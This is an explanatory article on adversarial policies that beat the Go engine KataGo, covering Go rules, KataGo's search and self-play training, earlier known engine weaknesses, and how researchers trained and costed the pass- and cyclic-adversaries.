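# Adversarial policies that defeat superhuman Go programs such as KataGo

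## Go, KataGo and what an adversarial policy is

Go is a board game for two players, and KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. An adversarial policy is a program trained to beat one particular opponent using only legal moves, regardless of how well it plays against anyone else. In 2022, researchers trained such programs against KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) reports that the best of them won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet loses to human amateurs. Several defences followed, but new adversaries beat all of them, according to the team's project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

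### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and Black goes first. Once placed, a stone stays where it is unless it is captured and removed from the board.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines (diagonals do not count) form a connected group. The empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in open space has four, and two stones side by side have six. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty, which removes all of its stones from the board. A group with one liberty is in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture it on the next move. A ladder is a chase in which one side can give atari move after move and the other can never gain enough liberties to escape.

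An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. If a white group has one single-point eye and Black has filled every liberty outside it, Black can capture the group by playing in the eye, its last liberty. If the group has two separate single-point eyes, Black can fill only one at a time. A black stone in either eye has no liberties and captures nothing, so the move is either illegal or a wasted stone, depending on the rule set. A group with two eyes is therefore alive. A group is pass-alive if no sequence of enemy moves could capture it even when its owner passes for the rest of the game.

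A group is dead if, against good play, its owner cannot make two eyes, connect it to a living group, or capture the stones around it. Dead stones can stay on the board until the end of the game, because strong players seldom bother to capture them. Calling a group "alive" or "dead" is therefore a prediction of what would happen if both sides played on, and a program can get it wrong. The prediction tends to be hardest when two groups without eyes surround each other. Usually the group with more liberties captures the other first. Sometimes, though, the two groups share their last liberties, and whoever fills one puts their own group in atari. Both sides then leave the position alone and both groups live, which players call seki.

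When a player captures a single stone, the opponent can sometimes capture one straight back, and the two could repeat this forever. The ko rule prevents this by forbidding the immediate recapture. The player who wants to retake must first play elsewhere, preferably making a threat that the opponent has to answer. Superko, a broader version of the rule, forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

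A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player then gets one point for every intersection that their stones occupy or surround. White also receives komi, typically 7.5 points, as compensation for moving second, and the half point rules out draws. If every intersection goes to one side or the other, Black needs 185 of the 361 to win. Human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The passing attack depends on the computer rules used in the 2022 experiments, which had no such step.

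When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with two or more handicap stones on the board. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to around 7 dan. A gap of one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9.

### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, released KataGo in February 2019. Its design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi without studying any human games. AlphaZero needed enormous amounts of computing, and Wu aimed to reach the same level with much less (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, had used 2,000 Nvidia V100 chips for about two weeks, or roughly 74 chip-years. KataGo overtook it after 19 days on about 27 such chips,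 or 1.4 chip-years. ELF OpenGo was already superhuman. Wang and colleagues note that it had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30.

KataGo's core is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a board position, described by 18 yes-or-no features for each point, including whether a stone stands there, whether that stone has one, two or three liberties, and whether a ladder would catch it. Ten more numbers describe the whole game, including komi and the ko rule in force. The network processes this input through many layers. Most of them combine the information at each point with that of its immediate neighbours, so information about distant stones spreads across the board step by step. Wu added layers that feed board-wide averages and maxima back to every point, which lets some kinds of information reach distant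 points in fewer steps.

Two outputs matter most here. The policy head gives a probability to each possible next move, passing included. The value head estimates the chance of winning. KataGo can simply play the policy head's first choice, and this is what "no search" means. Normally it first explores the consequences by Monte-Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps:

1. Start from the current position and walk down the tree of continuations examined so far, choosing at each position the move with the highest selection score.
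2. When the chosen move leads out of the tree, add the new position to it.
3. Run the network on that position, to get a value estimate and a set of probabilities for the moves that could follow.
4. Carry the value estimate back up the path and update the average value of every move along it.

Each round adds one visit, and the number of visits is the usual measure of how much the engine searches. When the search reaches its limit, KataGo plays, roughly speaking, the move with the most visits.

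The selection score decides where the effort goes. Wu gives it, for a candidate move *c*, as

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(visits to all the moves from this position) / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average value found so far beyond the move, P(c) the policy head's probability for it, and N(c) the visits it has already had. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has so far neglected.

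A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the policy head. Take a position with two sensible candidates, and say that the favourite keeps scoring exactly as well as the position did to begin with. For a move without any visits, Wu's version fills in a V(c) somewhat below the value of the position, by up to 0.2. If the policy head gives the second move a probability of 10%, the search tries it after about 16 visits. If the policy head gives it 0.1%, the first try comes only after about 35,000. Search can correct a bad first guess, in other words, but a move that the policy head has all but ruled out may need a vast budget before the engine looks at it even once. (Later versions changed some details. Since March 2022 KataGo has searched a graph, so that different move orders leading to one position can share their results.)

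KataGo's weights come from self-play. It began with random moves and played 4.2 million games against itself in that first run. Training pushes the policy head towards the distribution of visits that the search produced, and the value head towards the actual result of the game. The search usually finds better moves than the policy head alone, so training on its visits improves the policy head, which then makes later searches stronger. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and the final owner of each point. Wu's reason is that the result alone doesn't show which part of the board caused a loss, while an ownership error shows where the network misjudged the position.

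Wu knew that a program can spend too little of its search on good moves. During training, KataGo mixes random noise into the policy head's probabilities for the current move, giving the noise a quarter of the total weight. It also guarantees a minimum number of visits to each candidate move that the search has tried at least once. These measures help KataGo discover moves it underrates, but they work on one move at a time, in positions it reached by playing itself.

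### KataGo since 2020

Volunteers now generate KataGo's training games on their own graphics cards and upload them to a public training run that began in November 2020. By mid-November 2026, 1,520 people had contributed 106 million games, according to the KataGo project's training site. This run produced the main victim network of 2022, b40c256-s11840935168, which Wang and colleagues call Latest ("b40c256" means 40 blocks of layers with 256 channels each). The KataGo networks of that time had taken more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days to train, about thirty times as many as the 2019 original.

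KataGo's networks now differ from earlier ones in type as well as size. Version 1.17.0, released in July 2026, was the first official release to support transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The volunteers' training run switched to transformers in late August. The current release is 1.18.2, dated 30 August 2026.

A match in July 2026 gives some idea of how much stronger KataGo is than people. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it by two games to one, but he had two handicap stones. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete evenly with the best engines, so the organisers chose the stones and a time advantage to make the chances roughly equal. In the deciding game Shin had five hours and KataGo had 20 seconds a move. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in the Hong Kong paper 信報財經新聞, describes that game as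 a contest over territory without a big fight, which Shin won by 11.5 points. People had already beaten KataGo by copying the adversary's trick by hand, so PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is right to call Shin the first human to defeat it only if those wins are excluded. Unlike Shin, who played excellent Go with a handicap in his favour, the adversaries win without a handicap even though they play Go badly.

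### Adversarial policies

In machine learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and reward. The older way to attack a policy is to tamper with its input. Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, did this to programs that play Atari games from the screen image, and slight changes to the image were enough to make the programs play badly. They tried three attacks, all using full knowledge of the network, on four games and three training algorithms, and every combination was vulnerable.

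An attacker outside the laboratory can rarely alter a victim's inputs directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that a pedestrian can step into a self-driving car's view but cannot repaint individual pixels in its camera. They proposed a different threat model, or set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. The attacker controls another player in the same environment and influences what the victim sees only by acting there. The victim is already trained and its weights no longer change, so its replies can be treated as part of the environment. This turns a two-player game into a one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can tackle.

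Gleave and colleagues tried this on simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner failed to get past. The adversaries trained for less than 3% as many time steps as their victims.

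Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to confuse the runner. The researchers also tested the runner with its view of the opponent replaced by a fixed, typical reading. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose to 78%, but it won 99% of its games against the adversary. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw, and hardly at all by getting in its way. Further training against a given adversary protected the victim from that one, but when the researchers repeated the attack they found another that worked.

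Wang and colleagues applied this threat model to Go. Their adversary places stones or passes like any player, but it has more access to the victim than the attacker in Gleave and colleagues' work, which could observe only the victim's actions. The Go adversary has gray-box access, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read the weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo can also run its network on any position.

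Input tampering has also been tried in Go. Wang and colleagues discuss 2022 work in which Lan and others added two carefully chosen moves to a position and found that KataGo then played poorly at fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that the altered record makes it look as if KataGo had just chosen a bad move, and that an attacker who could dictate the victim's moves would have easier ways to win. A trained adversary has to get the victim to choose bad moves itself.

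### Exploitability and non-transitivity

Game theory has a measure for how badly an opponent could hurt a fixed player. The minimax value of a game is the result that perfect play guarantees. A player's exploitability is the amount by which the best possible opponent, one who knows exactly how this player behaves, can beat that value:

exploitability = (result of the best response to this player) − (minimax value)

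In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the minimax value is 0. A player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. If a player instead picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, the best response is to always pick paper. This wins 0.25 a game on average, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. An investigator who tested only "always rock" against this player would have measured 0 and missed the weakness.

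Exploitability is defined against the best possible opponent, so an attack by any particular adversary can only give a lower bound on it. Go has around 10^172 possible positions, too many for anyone to compute the best response and find the exact value. If an adversary won 97 games in 100 while playing each colour equally often, the victim's exploitability would be at least 0.47 in winning probability, which is 0.97 minus the 0.5 that two perfect players alternating colours would each score. A failed attack shows much less, because a better adversary may exist.

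A high win rate against KataGo does not establish that the winner has found some peculiar flaw, because the winner might just be stronger. Nobody thinks KataGo plays perfectly, and a perfect player would presumably beat it nearly every time by playing better Go. Wang and colleagues deal with this partly by counting the computation an attack uses, which excludes the trivial "attack" of training a second KataGo for longer or letting it search deeper. Mainly, they look for non-transitivity.

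A game is transitive if one can rank the players so that the higher-ranked always beat the lower-ranked, and non-transitive if there are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Rating systems such as Elo give each player a single number and so cannot represent a cycle. The people who run KataGo's training rate each network against a variety of others, and they say on their site that this is to avoid "rock-paper-scissors". The Go adversaries are part of such a cycle. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and most amateurs beat the adversary, so general strength cannot explain the adversary's wins over KataGo.

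### Why self-play looked safe

Many researchers had reason to expect that no such cycle would appear at KataGo's level. In self-play, the program always faces an opponent that is exactly as strong and improves at the same rate. If an exploit is easy to find, the program should find it, lose games to it, and learn to avoid it. Training on attacks is a known and moderately effective defence for image classifiers, and self-play looks like a built-in version of it.

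Theory also seemed to suggest that self-play would make KataGo hard to exploit. Go is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) has an exploitability of zero, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to one. Self-play can cycle between strategies if the game is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. But Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and others that real games such as Go become more transitive as the players get stronger. On that view, any cycles would occur early in training, a stage KataGo had long since passed.

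This reasoning is weak because the proofs cover idealised procedures, and KataGo's training differs from them. In fictitious play, a classic procedure with such a proof, each player makes the best possible response to the whole history of the opponent's play. KataGo's training instead makes a modest improvement to its current network and evaluates it in games between closely related versions, so it trains on the positions those versions tend to reach. If neither side heads for a certain kind of position, the training games contain few examples of it, and a mistake there rarely loses the program a game until an opponent deliberately seeks out such positions.

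## Weak points of Go engines known before the trained attacks

People who worked with Go engines knew of several kinds of position that self-play had not taught the engines to handle. Wang and colleagues list the main ones, drawing largely on conversations with David Wu. Each of these older weaknesses lacks at least one of three properties they single out in their own cyclic attack, which leads KataGo to build a group that loops round and joins itself, and then captures it. The cyclic attack works even when a top engine searches very deeply, it wins consistently, and it needs no exact sequence of moves or position.

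### Ladders

Beginners often learn the ladder before any other tactic. Suppose a white stone is in atari, meaning it has one liberty left. White extends and gains a second liberty, but Black fills one of the two, which puts White back in atari. White extends again, at a right angle to the last move, and Black gives atari again. The white chain zigzags diagonally across the board, and at each step White has only one move that might escape and Black has only one that keeps up the threat.

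If the chain runs into the edge or into black stones, White runs out of room and Black captures the whole chain. If it reaches another white stone, White escapes, and Black's stones are left scattered along both sides of the chain with so many weak points that White can often threaten two at once. A single stone in the far corner can therefore decide the fight, and sometimes the game.

Ladders are harder for engines to check than for human players, who can trace the diagonal by eye. A long ladder can run to 50 moves or more, so a search of 50 visits may not reach the end even if it explores no other moves. The network has to predict the outcome directly by relating stones at opposite ends of the board. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later in training than many other parts of the game. Engines of many designs misjudged ladders, mostly early in training or with little search,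 but sometimes even with thousands of visits per move.

Wu's remedy for ladders in KataGo is to have ordinary code work out the answer and give it to the network as an input feature. Without this help, ladders are a serious weakness because they are common, they can decide games, and a fair amount of search does not always correct the engine's mistakes. But an opponent benefits only if a ladder that matters comes up and the engine happens to misread it. Wang and colleagues point out that programmers can use Wu's remedy only for problems they know about and can write code to solve.

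### Large groups, a difficult opening and Mirror Go

Engines occasionally miss that one side can capture a group on the next move. The known cases involved very large groups in slightly unusual situations that an intermediate human player would easily have judged correctly. These lapses followed no consistent pattern for an opponent to exploit. Ordinary code again helps KataGo, this time by supplying liberty counts in its input. Those counts stop at three, so a group with seven liberties and no way of gaining more looks the same in that part of the input as one with twenty.

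The third weakness concerns joseki, the standard corner sequences played at the start of a game. One of them, Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, has extremely complicated variations in which a player must find a strange-looking move or fall behind. To address this, Wu added a large collection of Flying Dagger variations to KataGo's training. Other engines still played some of them badly when Wang and colleagues wrote their list. Exploiting this weakness does require an exact sequence, and a human who used it to gain an advantage in the opening would still have to keep that advantage for the rest of the game against a much stronger player.

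In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves, reflected across the board's diagonal. If White keeps the score level this way, White wins on komi. Engines do not normally train against this strategy, but they usually happen to play a good move that breaks the symmetry at some point in the game.

Wang and colleagues wrote a small program that plays Mirror Go, a strategy usable from any position, and moves to the nearest legal point when the mirrored one is occupied. It had little success against Latest, the main KataGo network of 2022, when Latest used at least four visits of search. They also tested it against networks with an extra rule that stops KataGo from passing too early. It very occasionally beat this protected version of Latest when Latest played without search. It was also the only one of four simple scripted strategies to win any games against a similarly protected older network,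 from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training.

### What people knew about looped groups

The same list includes looped groups. Wu suggested to the team that engines struggle to judge whether such a group is safe, perhaps because the network counts the same liberties repeatedly as information travels round the loop. These groups are very rare in normal play.

It is unclear how much of this anyone knew before the attack. Wang and colleagues added their list in the second version of the paper, which also introduced the cyclic-adversary (the program that carries out the cyclic attack), and the list gives no date for Wu's observation. They write that they learned of the weakness only after training that program, and that it was not known to be consistently exploitable. On this account, looped groups were at most a rare curiosity before 2022, and the attack emerged from training without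 a hint from the researchers.

### A simple win that KataGo often misses

Wang's team also built a position by hand to probe KataGo's blind spots. Black, to move, has several separate columns of stones, and White has a large group on the right. Two neighbouring black columns stay apart only if White fills both of the empty spaces between them. Black wins by following one rule:

1. If White plays between two black groups, connect those two immediately.
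2. Otherwise, connect any two groups that are still separate.

Once all the columns are connected, they surround the large white group, and Black captures it and wins. A human can apply the rule without deep calculation. But when KataGo played this position against a copy of itself, it lost as Black 40% of the time.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that the difficulty comes from the length of the chain of replies. Black must answer every challenge, and a single missed reply lets White through. They compare it to cliff walking, a textbook exercise in which a program learns to cross a grid along the edge of a cliff, where one wrong step undoes all the right ones. Small error rates add up quickly. If, for illustration, Black had to make 20 replies and got each one right 97.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the chain in about 60% of games. The measured 40% also depends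 on how White played, since White was KataGo too and may have missed chances.

A ladder is also a long chain of forced moves, but KataGo has code for reading ladders and none for reading the sequence on this hand-built board. The board is useless for winning games, though, because it looks nothing like a real game and an opponent could create it only if KataGo played moves that helped.

### Adding two meaningless stones

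Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, automated the search for positions that engines misplay. Starting from real games, they looked for places where one or two extra stones would make no difference to the game but would make an engine blunder.

KataGo's 40-block network, run with 800 visits, served as the judge of which added stones were meaningless. A stone counted as meaningless if it lay inside territory that already clearly belonged to one side and changed the judge's estimated chance of winning by no more than 0.1 compared with passing. The attack succeeded if the engine chose a good move in the original position but, after the stones were added, chose one that lowered its winning probability by at least 0.5. The original move had to remain good in the altered position so that a human could compare the two moves.

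In one example, KataGo plays Black with 50 visits and can kill a group of white stones. After the researchers add two stones, KataGo instead saves four of its own stones, giving up a much larger gain. The policy head now gives the killing move so little probability that 50 visits are too few to show how good it is.

Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, too many for the judge to examine in full. Lan and colleagues therefore ran the engine under attack first, which takes little computation, and used the judge only when the engine's output had changed enough to be promising. This step ruled out more than 99% of candidates. They also worked backwards from the end of each game, because a move that still matters late in the game usually mattered earlier. Together, these shortcuts usually made the search more than 100 times faster.

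A game counted as a success if any position in it produced a blunder. Two stones were enough in 92% to 97% of games against four engines playing without search: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a Taiwanese program called CGI. The tests with search covered only KataGo and only 19 games. Two stones produced a blunder in all 19 games at up to 25 visits, and in 13 at 50 visits. One stone was enough in only 4 games at 50 visits. (The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves at 50 visits, but its results give 68% for moves and 58% for a separate attack on the engine's estimate of who is winning.) KataGo did worse with a very small search than with none. One stone produced a blunder in 84% of games without search and in all games with five visits.

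Three amateur players, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, checked a random sample of 100 cases. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. When the engine had played without search, they could confirm all of its blunders. With search, they could confirm only 70%, because the engine tended to avoid obvious mistakes and the remaining ones were subtler. The evidence for blunders that any amateur would avoid is therefore stronger when the engine plays without search, which also makes it weaker.

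KataGo's network sees the recent moves as well as the stones, so Wang and colleagues' objection to the altered record applies to every case. The extra moves fill one turn for each player, and the engine under attack always appears to have just wasted its turn on a pointless stone or a pass. Lan and colleagues themselves found that many blunders came from relying too heavily on the last move. In the example above, the bare network finds the killing move if the record shows a different white move as the most recent. They then averaged the policy head's output over two orderings of the moves, which cut the attack's success rate against the bare network from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with two. The move history clearly contributes to the blunders, but most of them remained after this partial correction.

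The larger obstacle, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge, is that they could find such positions but had no way to steer an engine into them. They suggested training a program to do this.

### A trained best response to AlphaZero

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard, Lockhart and colleagues (2022) had already trained an opponent that starts from the empty board and makes only legal moves. They used it to estimate how exploitable a fixed player is. Its network and tree search were much like AlphaZero's, and the search used the fixed player's own policy to choose that player's moves. Against a random player, in games small enough for an exact calculation, the trained program usually won at least 95% of what a perfect exploiter could win.

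Researchers trained an opponent to exploit two versions of AlphaZero in Go, each using 800 visits a move. One followed the original design, and the other learned its value estimates in a different way. The modified version was stronger, winning about 77% of their games against each other, but it was also easier to exploit. The trained opponent won roughly 40% of its games against the modified version and only 20% against the original.

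These rates rose sharply when the opponent trained in stages against AlphaZero with 1, 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 visits. Timbers and colleagues report an improved win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues, reading the same training curves, give 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. Even at 65%, the opponent won most of its games against a searching engine without needing a prepared position, which was closer to a general method of winning than any of the other weaknesses.

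Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the victim's strength by chaining together ratings of other programs, but the result depended heavily on the starting point. One chain placed AlphaZero, at 800 visits, just below the best human player, another placed it around 300th in the world, and a third placed it slightly above Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to an earlier DeepMind program in 2016. They estimated that the victim was at least as strong as a top-200 professional, and possibly superhuman.

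The win rates also do not show why the trained opponent won. Timbers and colleagues do not describe the games it won or test it against weaker players, so it may have found a peculiar flaw or simply played better Go. Outsiders could not easily check which, because the copy of AlphaZero was proprietary.

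## How the adversaries were trained and what they cost

Wang and colleagues trained two adversaries with the same method. They first trained against Latest with no added defence, which produced the pass-adversary. It wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. They then added the pass-alive defence, a rule that stops Latest from making such passes, and trained again. This produced the cyclic-adversary, which wins by capturing a looped group. In both runs, they trained the adversary only to win, without specifying what kind of weakness to exploit.

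Most of the training program came from KataGo. The main changes are to the opponent in the training games and to how the adversary's search predicts that opponent's moves.

### Learning from games against a frozen victim

Gray-box access let the team play as many practice games against the victim as the hardware allowed and see how it would respond to positions that had not come up in a game. KataGo's weights are public, but the team did not use them, so the method is relevant to commercial programs that customers can run but not inspect.

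The team trained the adversary through victim-play, in which it plays against a victim whose weights never change, as in the robot experiments of Gleave and colleagues. Only the adversary learns, whereas in self-play one network plays both sides and learns from both. KataGo makes half the moves in a victim-play game, and if the adversary learned from those too, its policy head would start to imitate KataGo instead of learning to exploit it. The team therefore kept only the positions in which it was the adversary's turn. The adversary's policy and value heads learned from these positions in the same way as KataGo's do.

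The adversary's network is much smaller than Latest, with 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels compared with 40 blocks and 256 channels. Evaluating one position with Latest takes about 48 times as much arithmetic. According to Wu, KataGo used a network of the adversary's size for only about the first 18 hours of its 2019 run. The adversary searched with 600 visits a move, similar to KataGo's own searches in training.

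The team also removed KataGo's training with handicaps and varying komi, which helps make KataGo useful to people but which the adversary did not need. In the 2019 run, a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one before replacing it. The team dropped this test because training was stable enough without it. They kept KataGo's mixture of board sizes, from 7-by-7 up to 19-by-19, so only 35% of the training games were on a full-size board.

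### Starting from random weights

Both adversaries started with random weights, partly because the threat model ruled out copying the victim. Wang and colleagues also wanted the adversary to explore, and thought a network that already played like KataGo might just become a slightly better KataGo.

A random player loses essentially every game against a strong engine, and if all games end in the same result, there is no way to tell from the results which moves were better. In an early version of *Approximate Exploitability*, the trained opponent learned to beat a chess version of AlphaZero that had trained for 50,000 steps, but made no progress against versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. The researchers attributed this failure to the lack of a first win to learn from.

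KataGo's extra outputs, which predict the final score and the owner of each point, help the adversary learn from losses. Scores and ownership vary among lost games, so a network that loses 200 games in a row can still learn which stones tend to survive.

The other remedy was a curriculum, a series of opponents that starts weak and gets stronger. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the team could use those as opponents. For the pass-adversary they used six networks, all playing without search. The first was checkpoint 127, KataGo's strongest 20-block network, and the last was Latest. Once the adversary was winning more than 50% of its games against one network, it moved on to the next.

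The cyclic-adversary started much lower and went much further. Its curriculum had 28 stages, all with the pass-alive defence:

1. It began with eleven networks without search, from checkpoint 39, which is as small as the adversary itself, up to Latest. The threshold for moving on was again 50%.
2. It then faced Latest with 2 visits, 4 visits, 8 visits and so on up to 1,024, followed by 1,600 and 4,096. From 2 visits onwards the threshold was 75%.
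3. After 4,096 the visits doubled at each stage until they reached 131,072.

KataGo's published training history shows roughly how easy the start was. The third network in the list, checkpoint 63, comes from the first day of a 157-day run. It is rated −1184, while checkpoint 127, the sixth in the list, is rated 1645. That gap of 2,829 points is very large, since a gap of 400 already means that the stronger side should win about ten games for every one it loses.

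In the comments on the LessWrong post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a team member recalls that the team began to doubt whether the method could beat KataGo once they had blocked the passing attack. They considered cancelling the second run but kept it going, partly because they had idle chips. A few days later, the adversary's win rate suddenly rose. A team with a tighter budget might have stopped and concluded that the defence worked.

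The team also trained an adversary that started from the weights of checkpoint 63 instead of random ones. It learned to beat defended Latest by exploiting a flaw in the defence itself, but it lost to Latest without the defence.

### How the adversary's search predicts the victim

Ordinary tree search has to assume something about the opponent. KataGo's selection rule treats the opponent as a player with the same knowledge and the opposite goal. As before, it combines a move's average value V(c), its policy probability P(c) and its visits N(c), with V(c) always measured from the searching player's side. If N is the number of visits to all moves from the position and α is the constant that Wu set at 1.1, the search follows

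- on its own turn, the move with the highest V(c) + α × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c));
- on the opponent's turn, the move with the lowest V(c) − α × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)).

Standard tree search uses the same network to model both players' moves. This makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is the same program. In victim-play, the search would assume that the victim replies as the adversary would, which is wrong if the attack depends on mistakes that the victim makes and the adversary wouldn't.

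In adversarial Monte-Carlo tree search (A-MCTS), when the search reaches a position with the victim to move, it runs the victim's network and samples a move from the policy head's probabilities instead of searching for the victim's best reply. On the adversary's turns, it selects moves as standard MCTS does, except that the averages and visit counts leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there. A-MCTS excludes these positions because the adversary's value head has trained only on positions with the adversary to move.

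To illustrate the effect with made-up numbers, suppose the adversary can set a trap that fails only if the victim finds one particular reply. The adversary's chance of winning is 5% if the victim finds it and 90% otherwise. The victim's policy head gives that reply a probability of 3%. The adversary also has a solid alternative that gives it a 20% chance of winning.

Once ordinary search discovers the refutation, it sends most of its later visits there, and the value of the trap sinks towards 5%. The search therefore prefers the solid move. A-MCTS samples the refutation only 3% of the time, so its value for the trap settles near

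0.97 × 90% + 0.03 × 5% ≈ 87%

and the adversary sets the trap. Against a competent opponent this would be a terrible decision. It is the right one against a victim that really does miss the reply 97% of the time.

### Three versions of the prediction

The calculation is only as accurate as the 97% figure. A victim that searches may choose a reply that its policy head rates as unlikely, in which case the adversary has predicted the wrong move. The team compared three versions of A-MCTS, in which greater accuracy requires more computation.

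| Version | How it predicts the victim's reply | Accuracy | Cost of each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample (A-MCTS-S) | Draws from the victim's policy head | Very close for a victim without search, too weak a model of one that searches | One run of the victim's network |
| Symmetry-averaged (A-MCTS-S++) | Averages the policy head over rotated and reflected boards, then draws | Matches a victim without search, still too weak a model of one that searches | Up to eight runs |
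| Recursive (A-MCTS-R) | Carries out a new search with the victim's network | Matches a searching victim if given the same visits, apart from randomness | As many runs as the simulated search has visits |

The averaging in the second version copies KataGo's default behavior. Rotating a Go board by 90 degrees doesn't change the position, but the network may produce slightly different outputs for the two boards. KataGo reduces the effect of these differences by averaging the outputs over several of the eight possible orientations when it picks a move.

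Wang and colleagues trained both adversaries with the sample version of their search, which takes less compute and was mostly good enough. Averaging over board orientations did not improve the cyclic-adversary's results against defended Latest playing with 4,096 visits. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits of its own did not help either, and may have hurt.

The recursive version greatly improved the pass-adversary, which had trained only against victims without search. When Latest used 8 visits, the pass-adversary won 15% of its games with the sample version and 88% with the recursive one. An early cyclic-adversary also did better with recursion, but the final one already won so often that recursion made no measurable difference against victims with up to 128 visits. Against victims with more visits, the team found that recursion took too much compute to test in full. With a victim at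 4,096 visits, an adversary with 600 visits could need around 2.5 million runs of the victim's network to choose one move.

There are signs that a more accurate model of the victim would still help against victims that search deeply. A strong Go player on the team studied ten games that the cyclic-adversary lost to defended Latest with 1,600 visits. In four of them, the adversary missed a chance to make the decisive capture immediately or on its next turn. The adversary was using the symmetry-averaged version, which predicts the replies of a victim without search. Sometimes it delayed the capture because it wrongly predicted that the victim would leave the group undefended.

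One compromise that takes less computation is to simulate a much shallower search than the victim uses. The team took five positions in which the adversary had made a mistake that lost a won game against a victim using a million visits a move, and reran the adversary's choice of move with different amounts of simulated search. Ten simulated visits corrected two of the five mistakes, and 100 corrected three. The last one needed 100,000. Simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 visits a move, which is small next to the victim's million. Five hand-picked positions are weak evidence, but a smaller match with an earlier adversary suggested the same.

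Wang and colleagues also proposed training a copy of the victim's network to predict the moves the victim makes after searching. This would be as fast as the sample version during play, but it would require the victim's weights as a starting point. They left it for future work.

### Counting the computation

The team trained on four types of Nvidia chip, mostly newer and faster than the V100. They measured how quickly each type generated games and used those speeds to convert the training time to V100 GPU-days. The pass-adversary took 20.4 V100 GPU-days and the cyclic-adversary took 2,223.2.

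Estimating the cost of Latest took more work, because volunteers generated much of its training data on their own machines and nobody kept a complete record of the hardware. An earlier run, which ended in June 2020 and which the volunteers' run continued, is well documented. It used 28 V100 chips for 14 days, 36 for the next 24 days and 46 for the last 119 days:

14 × 28 + 24 × 36 + 119 × 46 = 6,730 V100 GPU-days

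The strongest network of that run had 1,229,425,124 rows of training data behind it, a row being one recorded position. Latest had 2,898,845,681. If each row cost the same on average, Latest took about 2.36 times as much computation, and Wang and colleagues put the total at 15,881 GPU-days. (Their printed numbers actually give about 15,869. The published figure comes out almost exactly if one uses the slightly smaller row count of checkpoint 127, so they may have mixed up two networks from the end of the same run. The percentages do not change.)

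They treat this as a lower bound, since the later rows probably took more compute. The earlier run began with small networks, while the volunteers used only networks of 40 blocks or more. The volunteers' full searches also used 1,500 visits, compared with 1,000 or fewer in the earlier run. The bound could be wrong, however, because KataGo stores evaluations and reuses them when the same position comes up again. This saves between 20% and 50% of the compute for a search, and the savings may have been larger in the later run.

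Dividing by 15,881 gives 0.13% for the pass-adversary and 14.0% for the cyclic-adversary. Counting games gives a rather different picture:

| | V100 GPU-days | Share of Latest's computation | Training games | Share of Latest's games | V100 time per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-adversary | 20.4 | 0.13% | 91,800 | 0.16% | 19 seconds |
| Cyclic-adversary | 2,223.2 | 14.0% | 1.01 million | 1.8% | 190 seconds |
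| Latest | at least 15,881 | – | 56.6 million | – | at least 24 seconds |

The pass-adversary's share of computation is nearly the same as its share of games. The cyclic-adversary's share of computation is almost eight times its share of games, because its average game took about eight times as long as one of KataGo's.

The attacker had to spend most of that time computing the victim's moves. At the end of the curriculum, Latest used 131,072 visits per move, 87 times as many as in the volunteers' full searches. At that setting, one move by the victim takes about 4.4 × 10^15 arithmetic operations, ignoring any reuse of stored evaluations. One move by the adversary takes about 2 × 10^13, even if each of its 600 visits runs both networks. So the victim's moves accounted for more than 99% of the arithmetic.

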